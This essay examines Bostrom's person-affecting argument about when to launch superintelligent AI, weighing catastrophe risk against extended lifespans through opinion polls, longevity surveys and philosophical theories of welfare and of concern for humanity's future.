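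In Bostrom's model, people with harder lives should want AI sooner because their quality of life could improve more. For a person with 40 years left who discounts the future at 3% a year and faces a starting risk of 50%, Bostrom finds that the best wait is 11.3 years if life after the launch would be no better than it is now, 6.7 years if it would be twice as good, and 4.1 years if it would be ten times as good. Further improvements make little difference, because even someone with a wretched life has to survive the launch to enjoy a better one.

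### Priority to the worse off

Suppose AI launches on the same date for two people, one with 60 years left and one with ten, and the risk starts at 50%. If we add up their expected years using the constant death rates in the table, the total is highest with a wait of 4.2 years. But many people think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. If years gained by the person with ten left count double, the best wait falls to about 2.4 years. Bostrom expects the same effect in the whole population, because the worse off tend to be those who would gain from an early launch.

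This depends on who counts as worse off. Bostrom finds it more plausible to compare people's whole lifespans than the years they have lived so far, a measure by which the young are worse off. He gives the example of a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a medicine that would let them live to 50. There is only one dose, and he doubts that the child has a stronger claim to it just for having lived fewer years. If whole lifespans are compared, people of about 80 in rich countries may be the worst off, because younger people can expect decades of medical progress and centenarians have already lived longer than most people will. This also favours an earlier launch.

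On another view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years. The young would then be worse off, since they might never reach 70, and the best delay to AI would be much longer. Bostrom replies that extra years look unappealing in old age mainly because of illness, loneliness and lost abilities, problems that superintelligence might remove. In a 1998 study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health, and the people who made decisions for them underestimated their reluctance to give up time.

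The study supports Bostrom's claim that very old people value staying alive, but it weakens his claim that the sick have less to lose. A patient who would give up at most one month in twelve to be in excellent health regards a year in her present health as at least eleven-twelfths as good as a year in excellent health. If she will soon die, she has a strong reason to want an early launch, but her poor health adds little to that reason.

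### What older and younger people say

Polls conflict on whether older people are more comfortable with the pace of AI. The AP-NORC poll of September 2026 fits Bostrom's argument, since 70% of adults under 30 thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 60% of those aged 60 and over (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). Younger voters were also more cautious on the Fox News question that set caution against China. But YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026) reports a gap in the opposite direction, and *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports almost no gap. In the Harris poll that Axios reported, the oldest generation was the most cautious by far.

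| Poll | Cautious answer | Youngest group | Oldest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris, 2025, in Axios | Companies should create AI slowly | 74% (Gen Z) | 91% (baby boomers) |
| Pew, February 2026, in Gottfried and colleagues | AI is advancing too quickly | 61–65% in every age group | 61–65% in every age group |
| YouGov, May 2026 | AI is moving too fast | 64% (under 30) | 79% (65 and over) |
| AP-NORC, September 2026, in Pointer | AI is developing too fast | 70% (under 30) | 60% (60 and over) |

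AP-NORC and YouGov offered nearly the same three answer choices, so wording alone is unlikely to explain why their results point in opposite directions. Sampling may explain some of the difference, since people sign up for YouGov's panel, while AP-NORC and Pew recruit theirs at random. Party politics may also have played a part, because older Americans lean Republican. If Republicans did become less worried about the pace of AI over the summer, average worry among older people would have fallen too.

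Young adults have reasons for caution that are unrelated to how long they can wait for AI. YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were somewhat or very worried that AI would replace jobs they or their families depend on. The Pew Research Center found that 73% of them expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country in June 2026, up from 61% two years earlier. Balara reports that 54% of voters under 30 expected AI to increase income inequality, compared with 33% of those aged 65 and over. A 25-year-old who is worried about her first job may give the answer that Bostrom's model predicts, but for a different reason, so even the AP-NORC result does little to confirm his argument.

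Older people don't seem to expect much from AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that only 17% of Americans aged 65 and over thought it would affect them positively over the next 20 years, the lowest share of any age group, and 29% weren't sure. Some may have assumed they would not live through most of those 20 years. Others may never have heard that AI might lengthen their lives, since only 20% of this age group had heard a lot about chatbots, compared with 66% of adults under 30.

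These results can't refute Bostrom, because his claim is about people's interests, and he warns that their stated wishes may differ. But advocates of speed can't claim that older Americans are asking for an early launch, because most of them said the opposite in every one of these polls. Age is also a crude guide to how close someone is to death, since many 60-year-olds can expect to live another 25 years and some 35-year-olds have a fatal illness. Polling seriously ill people and their caregivers would be a much better test than comparing age groups.

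### Richer and poorer people

Bostrom's argument also implies that poorer people should be keener on AI than richer people, but in the United States they are less keen. A Quinnipiac poll in April 2025 found that 59% of people earning less than $50,000 a year expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 60% of the more affluent expected more good than harm (Barron 2025, *Quinnipiac Poll*). Quinnipiac found a similar divide a year later. Fox News found that 54% of voters in households with incomes of $100,000 or more had a favourable view of AI, compared with 43% of all voters.

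The answers to these questions don't suggest that poorer Americans are impatient for AI, though the questions were about AI in general, and someone can dislike AI and still want a cure quickly. YouGov found that 56% of people with family incomes under $50,000 were worried about AI replacing jobs they rely on, compared with 47% of those with higher incomes. A family without savings would also suffer more from a lost job, and may see only the risk if they doubt that the gains from AI would reach them.

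Resentment of the rich may be a smaller part of the explanation than it seems. Balara reports that voters earning less than $50,000, who stood to lose from a wider income gap, were less likely to expect AI to widen it than those earning more (37% compared with 49%).

Low-income Americans are a poor guide to the wishes of people in the poorest countries, who matter more to Bostrom's argument. Life expectancy at birth can be over 25 years lower there than in the richest countries. People there are younger on average, and Bostrom points out that this considerably narrows the gap in remaining years but does not close it. The average person there is poorer and likely to die sooner, so she has two reasons to want an early launch, if its benefits would reach her.

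### When a minority has more at stake

Labow reports that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was too slow. A utilitarian adds up gains and losses instead of counting people, and would still side with the 8% if their total gains from faster AI exceeded the total losses of the 64%. That would require the average person in the 8% to have more than eight times as much at stake as the average person in the 64%. Gottfried and colleagues found 63% and 2%, which would raise the required ratio to more than thirty. A smaller ratio would be enough if we also gave priority to the worse off and the minority were worse off.

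The required ratio also depends on the proposal. The 27% in the AP-NORC poll who thought the pace was about right would presumably object to any change. They would join the 8% who wanted faster AI in opposing a slowdown, and these opponents would need less than twice as much at stake as the supporters. If the proposal were to speed AI up, they would side with the 64% who wanted it slower, and the 8% would need more than eleven times as much at stake as their opponents. Strong minority interests are therefore a much better argument against a slowdown than for acceleration.

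People quite plausibly have very different amounts at stake. Suppose a one-year delay would cut the catastrophe risk from 20% to 18%. Someone who would die during that year loses an 80% chance of living another 1,400 years, or 1,120 expected years. A survivor gains two percentage points, or about 28 years, so the dying person has forty times as much at stake. But only about one person in 125 dies in a year, and the combined gains of the other 124 outweigh her loss. If the risk starts at 5%, the delay lowers it by only half a point and each survivor gains about seven years, so her loss outweighs their combined gains.

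This calculation would support the 8%'s position only if they were the people about to die, and the polls provide no evidence that they are. Some of them may be investors or enthusiastic chatbot users, and many dying people may be among the 64%. Some people who want slower AI also believe their own lives are at stake, because they fear a hasty launch will kill them.

Better survey questions would help only up to a point. A pollster could ask how strongly people feel, but two people who answer "very strongly" may have very different amounts to lose. Asking how much people would pay for faster or slower AI would favour the rich, since a dying man with no savings can offer less than a healthy millionaire who wants better software. Asking how much risk people would accept for an earlier cure would show how they weigh one part of their lives against another, but not how their welfare compares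 with anyone else's.

### Grandparents and grandchildren

We have assumed so far that each person cares only about her own life. Concern for relatives would make grandparents want a later launch than they otherwise would, and grandchildren an earlier one. Bostrom thinks these two effects roughly cancel. Haggstrom takes the reasoning to be that concern between two people is usually mutual.

The number of relatives doesn't change this balance, because every tie links one grandparent to one grandchild. But one of them may care more than the other. Suppose a grandmother has ten years left, her grandson has 60, and the risk starts at 50%. If each considered only their own life, she would wait four months and he would wait nearly thirteen years, and the best compromise would be 4.2 years. If they care about each other equally, the best compromise is still 4.2 years, as Bostrom's argument implies.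 If she values his life as much as her own, but he values hers only a quarter as much as his, it rises to nearly six years.

Many people would probably give up more for their children and grandchildren than they would expect them to give up in return. If so, concern for relatives favours a longer delay. Bostrom allows for a slight shift towards longer delay if the old get priority as the worse off, because their concern for younger relatives then counts for more too. But a daughter watching her father die may want a cure far more urgently than he wants safety for her.

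Polls of parents have not settled the matter. Balara reports that mothers were more likely than fathers to choose the careful approach to AI, but women were also more likely than men to choose it, so the difference may have little to do with having children. A pollster could learn more by asking people when they would want a launch if only their own lives were at stake, then asking again with their families included. Without that comparison, a grandmother who answers "too fast" may be saying what she wants for her grandson, in which case her answer is very little evidence about whether an early launch would be good for her.

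## Do people want the longer lives they are promised?

A grandmother may also have little interest in an early launch because she does not want to live for centuries. According to the preference theory of welfare, added years benefit a person only to the extent that she wants them, or wants things that take more time than she has. Most of the gain in Bostrom's model comes from added years, so it shrinks quickly for people who want fewer of them.

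A woman of 33 who expects to live to 73 without AI should accept a now-or-never launch at any risk below about 97% if she wants all 1,400 years. If she wants to live only to 120, the launch offers her 87 more years instead of 40, and the limit falls to about 54%. If she wants to live only to 90, it falls to about 30%. That last limit would rise to about 65% if life after the launch were twice as good as life now, so an advocate of speed can still argue from quality of life even if people don't want to live much longer.

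### Living to 120

Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond* (2013) surveyed 2,012 American adults by telephone about medical treatments that would slow ageing and let the average person live to at least 120. When asked whether they personally would want these treatments, 38% said yes and 56% said no. The survey also asked, "If you had your choice, how long would you like to live?" The median answer was 90, about 11 years above American life expectancy at the time, and only 9% wanted to live past 100.

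People had reasons to refuse other than the number of years. The question did not say whether the extra decades would be healthy. Two-thirds of respondents thought only wealthy people would get the treatments, and two-thirds thought scientists would offer them before fully understanding the health effects. More than half had never heard of the idea. Yet 68% expected most other people to want the treatments, so some may have declined because asking for so much more life sounds greedy.

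### With a promise of good health

Donner, Fortney and colleagues (2016) argued in *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public* that people refuse long lives because they picture decades of frailty. They asked 1,000 members of an online panel whether they would want to live to 85, 120, 150 or indefinitely. The share who chose to live to 85 fell from 65% when only the mind or only the body would stay young to 20% when both would, and in that last case 42% chose to live indefinitely.

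That contrast probably exaggerates the effect of promising health, because decades with a young body and a failing mind would be unusually grim. In a second survey, of 1,500 people, 74% wanted to live to 120 or longer with guaranteed health and 57% without the guarantee. Even the lower figure is well above the 38% who wanted the treatments in 2013, perhaps because respondents that year had to imagine taking a new drug.

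Other pollsters who promised health found less enthusiasm. *One in six Britons want to live forever* (Smith, 2018) reports a YouGov poll about a life without ageing or ill health. YouGov's *Will it be possible to live forever?* covers another about living forever at the bodily age of one's choice. Futurism's *Only One Third of US Adults Would Take an Immortality Pill* describes a survey about living forever at one's current age. Most recently, Rosenthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Life aspirations, risk-benefit perceptions, and public acceptance of candidate gerotherapeutic medications*, asked adults in Singapore how long they would want to live if they could keep their best physical and mental health forever.

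| Survey | What the question offered | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 2,012 US adults | Treatments to slow ageing and live to at least 120 | 38% would want them, 56% would not |
| Donner and colleagues, 1,000 Americans | Lasting youth of mind and body | 80% would live to 120 or longer, including 42% with no limit |
| Smith, British adults | No ageing, with good physical and mental health | 40% would not want to reach 100, about one in six would live forever |
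| YouGov, British adults | Living forever at a chosen bodily age, with a sound mind | 41% yes, 42% no |
| Futurism, about 900 US adults | A pill to live forever at one's current age | 33% yes, 42% no, 25% unsure |
| Rosenthal and colleagues, 2,003 Singapore adults | The best physical and mental health forever | About 65% want 60 to 90 years, about 8% want more than 120 |

The answers that surveys offer explain part of the spread in results. Donner and colleagues offered nothing between 85 and 120, so a person who wanted to reach 100 had to pick an age well above or below it. Someone who wants to live 300 years can't say so when the only choice is whether to live forever. But this doesn't explain why at most about 35% of people in Singapore wanted to live past 90.

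Rosenthal and colleagues suspect a cultural difference, citing an earlier study in which Americans and Germans tended to want longer lives than people in Hong Kong and Taiwan. *How Long Would You Like to Live?* mentions a 2018 internet survey in which 1,500 Japanese people wanted to live to 77 on average, several years less than they could expect. Well over half of the world's people live in Asia, so if these answers are typical there, the average person alive today wants far fewer extra years than Bostrom's model gives them.

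People also set conditions other than health. In a YouGov poll about living forever, 18% said they would do so if they had to give up all human contact, and 13% if they had to live in extreme poverty. *Preferred life expectancy and the association with hypothetical adverse life scenarios* reports a survey of 825 Norwegians aged 60 and over, who were asked, "If you could choose freely, until what age would you wish to live?" The average answer was 91. The prospect of dementia lowered that age most, followed by chronic pain, becoming a burden, loneliness, poverty and losing a spouse. Someone with such wishes might gain little from a superintelligence that cured ageing but left her poor and alone.

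### Patients in their eighties

In National Geographic's *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life*, 64% of American adults said they would choose a shorter life free of physical and mental decline over a longer one with frailty. But most people who answer these surveys have to imagine being old and ill, and people who are already frail often choose differently.

In *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older*, which Bostrom cites, Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues (1998) questioned 414 patients at four American medical centres. Under a third rated their quality of life as excellent or very good, yet more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life in exchange for excellent health. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say*, 41% would give up no time at all. On average, patients valued a year in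 their current health as much as 9.7 months in excellent health.

One in five of the people who would make decisions for these patients, mostly spouses and adult children, overestimated by at least three months how much time the patient would give up. Patients who would give up less time were also more likely to want resuscitation, which suggests that they valued staying alive and had not misunderstood the question. A year later, the surviving patients were willing to give up slightly less time than before.

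The researchers excluded hospice patients and anyone who could not manage an interview, so they missed many people with strong reasons to want their lives to end. Even among those they interviewed, 6% would have preferred two weeks or less in excellent health to a year in their current health. *States worse than death among hospitalized patients with serious illnesses* (2016) notes that a significant minority of people, and sometimes a majority, rate conditions such as severe dementia as worse than death. In *Measuring patients' medical treatment preferences in advance care planning*, 77% of patients preferred care that was more likely to shorten their lives but caused no major health problems.

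Researchers also disagree about whether people value life in poor health more as they age. *Preferences for health-related quality of life* describes a Dutch study in which older people were willing to give up fewer years of life for better health than younger people were. But in *A note on the relationship between age and health-related quality of life*, Cubi-Molla, Shah and colleagues (2018) found that the oldest people in a British study rated imagined states of ill health lower than younger people did.

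Tsevat thinks his patients answered as they did because people adapt to illnesses they once thought they could not endure. If he is right, a healthy 40-year-old who wants to die at 85 may misjudge what she will want at 84. But the patients were talking about the next year, and someone who would want another year at every age may not now want to live a thousand more.

### A full life at seventy

Bostrom distinguishes the "full cup" view, that a life is complete at about seventy, from the "fair innings" view in medical ethics, that people who die before the normal age miss their fair share of life. If people normally lived to 500, the fair share would rise to 500 years, but on the full cup view a life would still be complete at about seventy.

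If the full-cup view is right, a 30-year-old who expects to live to 70 would gain almost nothing from extra centuries, and a launch would risk the 40 years that matter. She could still accept a risk of up to 50% if the choice were to launch now or never, and if success would make those 40 years twice as good. A 75-year-old would lose little in a catastrophe.

Bostrom thinks the view that years lose their value at seventy confuses age with its hardships. He asks why this should be true for someone who has regained her youthful health and whose friends and family can expect to live on with her.

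The surveys mostly support Bostrom. Only 14% of Pew's respondents wanted to live to 78 or less, and people aged 65 and over were less likely to want this than younger adults (6% against 19%). The hospital patients were well past seventy and still placed a high value on their time. The best evidence against him comes from Singapore, where most respondents wanted to live no longer than 90 years even in perfect health. But they were asked to assume only good health, so they may still have feared loneliness or poverty.

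### Boredom

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that endless life would not be worth wanting, even in perfect health. *The Makropulos Case* (1973) discusses Elina Makropulos, a character in a Karel Čapek play who takes an elixir and stays 42 for three hundred years. She becomes bored, cold and indifferent, and finally refuses another dose and dies. Williams argued that people need wishes that give them a reason to stay alive, such as finishing a book or raising a child. If Elina's personality never changes, she eventually does everything that a person like her could care about. If it changes enough to keep giving her new wishes, those wishes may be so unlike her present ones that she has no reason now to look forward to satisfying them.

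John Martin Fischer replied in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994) that many pleasures don't wear out. Someone who climbs a mountain to prove that she can doesn't need to do it again, but people return to music, good food and friends for decades. With enough variety and time in between, they could keep doing so.

Even if Williams is right about eternity, a longer life could still bring large gains. He agreed that death is bad for a person who still has reasons to live. Someone who grew tired of life at 200 would have gained more than a century of life, provided she was then free to stop living.

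### Accepting death or getting used to it

Advocates of faster AI may suspect that people are content with 90 years only because they have never had the chance of more. Philosophers call a preference adaptive if a person has come to want less because she could not have more. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of a fox that decides the grapes it cannot reach are sour. Elster distinguished the fox's unnoticed change in what it wants from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might. He doubted that we should rely on adaptive preferences when deciding what is good for people.

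Martha Nussbaum gave more serious examples in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She met malnourished women in an Indian village without reliable clean water who had apparently felt no anger about their condition until a government programme encouraged them to see it as wrong. But she did not think all adaptation was bad. A child who gives up wishing to fly like a bird is probably better off. Nussbaum judged such cases against a list of things that everyone should be able to have, beginning with a human life of normal length. The village women lacked things on that list. Someone content to die at 90 has already had a life of normal length, so Nussbaum's standard gives little reason to dismiss that person's wish.

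Bostrom takes a harsher view of accepting death in his short story *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2005). A dragon, which stands for ageing, eats thousands of people every day. After failing to kill it, people build a railway to carry victims to it and persuade themselves that being eaten is natural and even dignified. When engineers propose a missile, some people object, but the missile kills the dragon and the king regrets not starting sooner. The story shows how people might come to praise what they can't prevent, but not that real people have done so. The missile also endangers only the dragon, and people who hated the dragon could still refuse a weapon that had a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

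Elster suggested that if a person is free to have something or go without it, and still does not want it, necessity has not shaped her wish. Nobody can yet choose to live to 150, so researchers have to look for indirect signs that people have adapted their wishes to what seems possible. If they have, those who think much longer lives are possible should want them more. Pew Research Center found that people who expected average lifespans to rise dramatically by 2050 were more likely to want life-extending treatments. But they may have expected longer lives because they wanted them. An experimenter could test this by telling half of a random sample that such treatments were close and the other half that they were very unlikely, while promising both groups good health.

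When Donner and colleagues promised people lasting youth, some raised the age they wanted to reach from 85 to 120. This switch is not good evidence of adaptation, because they may always have wanted a long and healthy life and chosen 85 only to avoid decades of decline.

If acceptance of death is a settled value, it should last as death approaches. Older people in Norway and the United States say they want to live to a later age than younger people do, which suggests that many people change their minds. But *How Long Would You Like to Live?*, which followed people in Japan for 25 years, found that those who wanted shorter lives were more likely to die during the study. The oldest people in any survey may therefore be the ones who always wanted to live longest. To find out whether people change their minds, researchers would have to ask the same people repeatedly while they were still healthy.

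Safe anti-ageing drugs would allow a more direct test of whether people want longer lives, but their popularity could be misleading. In Singapore, about a third of people were willing to take existing medicines to optimise their health, and Rosenthal and colleagues found that this willingness was unrelated to how long they wanted to live. Many people might take an anti-ageing drug to protect their hearts or memories without caring whether they reached 130.

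If we discount a wish to die at 90 because people get used to the idea of death, we may also have to discount the hospital patients' refusal to give up a month of life for better health, because people get used to illness too. An advocate of speed who accepts the patients' answers but rejects the acceptance of death needs to explain why. She could say that the patients knew what a year of illness was like, while nobody has yet experienced being healthy at 150.

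## Does a wish about the pace of AI count towards a person's welfare?

A wish for slower AI is about what laboratories and governments do, unlike a wish to live to 90, which is about the person's own life. Most people who want slower AI will never meet anyone who builds it. On the simplest preference theory of welfare, this difference doesn't matter, and a slowdown would benefit everyone who wants one, whatever its other effects.

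We can estimate how large that benefit would have to be to change the result of Bostrom's calculation. Suppose the catastrophe risk starts at 5%, a year's delay lowers it to 4.5%, and 0.8% of people die during the year. If survivors of a launch can expect 1,400 more years, the average person loses about 2.7 expected years from the delay. Suppose also that people worldwide are split as Americans were in the AP-NORC poll, and that the 35% who didn't answer "too fast" would dislike the delay as much as the other 64% would welcome it. The delay would then be worthwhile only if each person valued getting their way on AI as much as about nine years of their own life. Few people can care that much about pace alone, and this example is already a close call, because at that death rate waiting becomes worthwhile once the risk is above about 6%.

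### Strangers and prime numbers

Many philosophers think the simple theory counts too many wishes towards a person's welfare. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting her to recover. Much later, after he has forgotten her, she does. On the simple theory her recovery makes his life go better, which Parfit found implausible. Shelly Kagan gave a more extreme case in *Normative Ethics* (1998). A lover of prime numbers wants the number of atoms in the universe to be prime. If it is, he will never know, and nothing in his life will be different.

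Some preference theorists respond that a person must at least be aware that she has got what she wanted. That would exclude the wishes about the atoms and the forgotten stranger, but it might not exclude the wish for slower AI, since a slowdown would be in the news. People might still struggle to tell whether AI was developing more slowly than it otherwise would have.

Ronald Dworkin had a different objection, about fairness. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he distinguished personal preferences, about what one gets oneself, from external preferences, about what other people get. Suppose a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and many people who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes. If the town counts their wishes, each swimmer's interest counts more than once because swimmers are popular. Similarly, a retired woman might want slower AI so that truck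 drivers can keep their jobs. If we count her wish as well as theirs, the drivers gain an advantage over people with fewer sympathisers.

Dworkin was discussing which preferences a utilitarian may use to justify a policy, so his argument leaves open whether the retired woman benefits from getting her wish. His rule would also exclude some wishes for faster AI, such as that of a healthy person who wants it for the sake of strangers with cancer.

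### Wishes about one's own life

The usual response is to count only wishes about a person's own life towards her welfare. Mark Overvold argued for a version of this view in *Self-Interest and the Concept of Self-Sacrifice* (1980). If a person's interest is whatever she most wants, all things considered, then a mother who willingly dies to save her son has acted in her own interest, and self-sacrifice is impossible. Overvold therefore counted only wishes for things that could not happen unless the person existed at the time. The mother's wish to see her son graduate counts because she has to be there to see it, but her wish that he graduate, with or without her, doesn't count.

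Parfit's version, the success theory, is less strict. He imagined an exile who wanted to be a good parent but has lost touch with his children. Their lives go badly without his knowledge, partly because of mistakes he made in raising them. On the success theory, this is bad for him because he has failed at something he spent much of his life trying to do. Events far away or after a person's death can therefore count towards her welfare if they determine whether her own efforts succeeded.

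The wish for AI to develop more slowly fails Overvold's test, because AI could slow down even if the person who wanted it to didn't exist. But several of the wishes that lead people to want slower AI would pass.

| What someone may want from slower AI | Does it pass Overvold's test? | Where it could enter Bostrom's calculation |
|---|---|---|
| To keep her job | Yes | The quality of her years |
| To see her children grow up | Yes | The length and quality of her years |
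| To live in a world she understands | Yes | The quality of her years |
| That her children live long after she dies | No | Her children's own years |
| That humanity continue after everyone now alive has died | No | Nowhere |

Someone could get a wish past the test by rewording it. For example, she could say that she wants "to live in a world where humanity has a future", which requires her to exist. Parfit anticipated this. He imagined a person who wants his life to be one in which all his desires come true, whatever they concern, and replied that such a desire isn't really about his life. That seems right, but Parfit offered no precise rule for telling real cases from reworded ones.

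Haggstrom complains that Bostrom considers people's well-being and hardly considers their preferences. The table suggests this is only partly fair. If a person wants to work and to understand the world around her, and expects AI to prevent both, Bostrom's model can include those wishes as a lower quality of life after the launch. With discounting at 3% a year and no change in quality, she should accept a now-or-never launch at any risk below 44%. If she expects life afterwards to be three-quarters as good as now, the limit falls to about 26%. If she expects it to be only half as good, she should refuse even a risk-free launch. However, Bostrom works out only cases in which life after the launch is as good as now, or better.

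Bostrom gives a reason to hope that AI could help satisfy people's wish to live in a world they understand. In his reply to Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, he pointed out that most devices are already black boxes to their users, and that even highly educated people lack a theory of quantum gravity, so AI could explain a great deal that people don't understand now. However, someone who has never minded her ignorance of physics may mind very much if she can no longer tell who makes the decisions that affect her, or what her own work is for. Better explanations might help with that too, but only if she could check them.

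### Ends and means

Suppose a woman who wants slower AI learns that her job, her family and the rest of humanity will be equally safe at any speed. If she then stops caring about the pace, she wanted slower AI only as a means to that safety. Preference theorists usually count only what people want for its own sake, so her wish about pace would not count separately towards her welfare.

A truck driver might want AI to slow down because he thinks self-driving trucks will soon replace him. If he is right and a slowdown saves his job, he benefits by keeping it, and counting his wish for slower AI as well would count the same benefit twice. If his job was never in danger, the slowdown gives him only relief from worry, even though he got what he asked for. We can say this without asking the harder question of what he would want if he knew more, because he wanted the slowdown in order to keep his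 job, and it made no difference to whether he kept it.

Some people may want slower change for its own sake. One commenter on Bostrom's paper pointed out that many people, religious or not, distrust human hubris and might find a world transformed by superintelligence almost as repellent as the end of humanity. In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), the philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a milder attitude of this kind, that we have reason to keep existing valuable things even when we could replace them with something somewhat better. Someone who feels this way about her town or her craft may want gradual change as an end in itself.

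Pollsters haven't asked people whether they want slower AI as a means or as an end. But the worries people most often report are about jobs, loss of control and the motives of AI companies, and people with those worries want slower AI because of what they think it will prevent. Fulfilling most wishes for slower AI would therefore probably add little to anyone's welfare directly. A slowdown would benefit these people mainly if it actually protected their jobs, families or humanity.

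### The argument on LessWrong

On the forum LessWrong, readers of Bostrom's paper argued at length about whether people care what happens to humanity after they die. Kulveit began by objecting that the paper's measure of welfare leaves out people's wish for the world not to end, and Bostrom answered that this wish belongs in a separate analysis.

That answer leaves out the fact that the people who have the wish are alive now. A later commenter noted that a person-affecting view that respects people's goals should give some weight to a living person's strong concern for humanity's survival. The same reasoning applies to Parfit's thought experiment in which everyone chooses to live for a thousand years without children. On the simple preference theory, the end of human history would be worse for anyone who had wanted humanity to continue, so even a strict person-affecting view could count it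 as a loss.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made this argument most forcefully. He wrote that existing people do care about humanity's future, and that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and hundreds of years ahead for nuclear waste. He was confident that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if they all lived happily until they died. He also argued that if earlier generations had reasoned as Bostrom does, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality and probably wiped themselves out.

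Habryka's argument about earlier generations is weaker than it looks. In Bostrom's simplest model, a person should refuse a gamble with a 10% risk of death if she thinks her chance of a 1,400-year life is below about 0.3%, and a medieval alchemist's customers should have thought their chance was far lower. The argument works better against a generation with a modest but real chance of success.

Bostrom replied that voters and governments don't usually give much weight to people who might exist in future millennia, and care relatively little even about living people in other countries. Governments spend much less on nuclear waste and the climate than on amenities for their present citizens. Because they also leave large debts behind, they may be making future generations worse off overall. Habryka accepted that people care less about future generations than about themselves. But he said the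 paper assumed that people are indifferent to extinction as long as everyone now alive is happy, which he thought was drastically different from caring less about future people.

Another commenter defended the paper on different grounds. He thought most people care chiefly about themselves, their families and their friends, all of whom are alive now. If so, measuring people's welfare by what they want leads to much the same conclusion about AI as measuring it by the length and quality of their lives. As evidence, he pointed out that birth rates are falling around the world, that political debate is almost entirely about the living, and that emissions keep rising despite decades of concern about the climate. He said people probably care somewhat about humanity's future, but they would have to care a great deal for that to outweigh their interest in avoiding Alzheimer's disease and keeping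 their parents alive.

His examples are weaker evidence than he suggests. A couple may decide against a third child because of the cost of housing and still be horrified at the thought of nobody having children. A driver can buy petrol while wishing that everyone would use less, because her own use has almost no effect on the climate. Governments may also neglect the distant future because they can't predict it, as Habryka argued. Extinction is an exception, because anyone can predict that it would leave a country with no future.

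### Is extinction uniquely bad?

The same commenter also cited *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), an experimental study by Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber with a total of 2,507 British and American participants. In the main experiment, people compared three outcomes adapted from an example of Parfit's: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and a catastrophe that kills everyone. They judged whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Parfit thought the second difference was by far the greater, because extinction would also end everything that humanity could still achieve. The researchers described people who agreed with him as finding extinction "uniquely bad". They gave other groups altered versions of the question.

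| Version of the question | Share who found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|
| Catastrophes that kill people | 23% |
| Catastrophes that kill zebras | 44% |
| Catastrophes that leave people unable to have children | 47% |
| Catastrophes that kill people, with a prompt to consider the long-term consequences | 50% |
| Catastrophes that kill people, where any survivors would go on to create a far better world | 77% |

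The commenter accurately quoted the study's finding that people who are asked in the most straightforward way do not find extinction uniquely bad. But this doesn't show that they care little about humanity's future. Killing 80% of the eight billion people alive would mean 6.4 billion deaths, and killing the rest would add 1.6 billion. Someone who cared only about the living should think the first loss four times as bad as the second. Someone who also valued humanity's future as highly as four billion lives should still think the first loss worse, because the second would be equivalent to 5.6 billion deaths. The 23% figure is therefore compatible with very strong concern for the future.

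The answers also changed a lot depending on which aspects of extinction people thought about. Schubert and his colleagues concluded that people focus on the immediate deaths and don't consider what would be lost later unless prompted. The 77% figure is awkward for advocates of faster AI because they promise that a successful launch would lead to a far better world, which is the kind of future that makes most people think extinction is uniquely bad.

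A later series of studies suggests that people's concern about extinction is real but limited. In *How Important Is the End of Humanity?* (2023), Matthew Coleman and colleagues surveyed people in the United States and China and found that they wanted society to spend much more on preventing extinction. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but people thought it would have to be about 30% before preventing it became the highest priority. These results fit neither Habryka's strongest claims nor the idea that people care almost exclusively about the living.

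Both sets of researchers asked people what would be bad or what society should do, not what they wanted for themselves. A woman could judge that extinction would be a moral disaster even if it would not be bad for her in particular. Her concern counts towards her own welfare only if there is some connection between humanity's future and her own life.

### Depending on people not yet born

Samuel Scheffler described such a connection in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), where "afterlife" means the lives of other people after one's own death. He asked readers to imagine that they will live out their normal lives, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He also considered P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humanity has become infertile. Infertility in itself shortens nobody's life, but nobody will be born to replace the people now alive.

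Scheffler thought that most people in these situations would lose much of their reason for doing what they do. Cancer research would seem pointless if a cure was decades away. Political reform and building a bridge would seem pointless too, and perhaps even writing a novel. Everyone now alive will be dead in little more than a century, and we carry on without despair, but many of us would despair if we learned that nobody would come after us. Scheffler concluded that, in this respect, the existence of strangers who aren't yet born matters more to us than our own survival.

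In a reply published in the same book, Harry Frankfurt thought that Scheffler had exaggerated, since music, friendship and relief from pain would still be worth having if humanity were about to end. Susan Wolf suggested that people might find purpose in looking after one another. The infertility version of Schubert's question is a rough test of Scheffler's claim because nobody in it dies. Participants were almost evenly divided, but they were judging how bad the outcome was, while Scheffler's claim is about whether people would still value what they do.

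His scenarios also differ from an AI catastrophe, which would leave nobody alive to despair. But he also observes that many of the things people devote themselves to can succeed only if others come later, and this applies in both cases. A teacher wants her pupils to use what she taught them, and someone who records a dying language wants others to speak it. If humanity ended next year, both would have failed at something central to their lives. On Parfit's success theory, that failure would be bad for them in addition to the loss of years of life. Their wish for humanity to continue is therefore partly a wish about their own lives, although it fails Overvold's test.

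This concern may not matter equally to everyone. Someone whose main projects will end with her own generation has less at stake here. A person who expected to live for 1,400 years might also rely less on successors, since she could finish more of her work herself.

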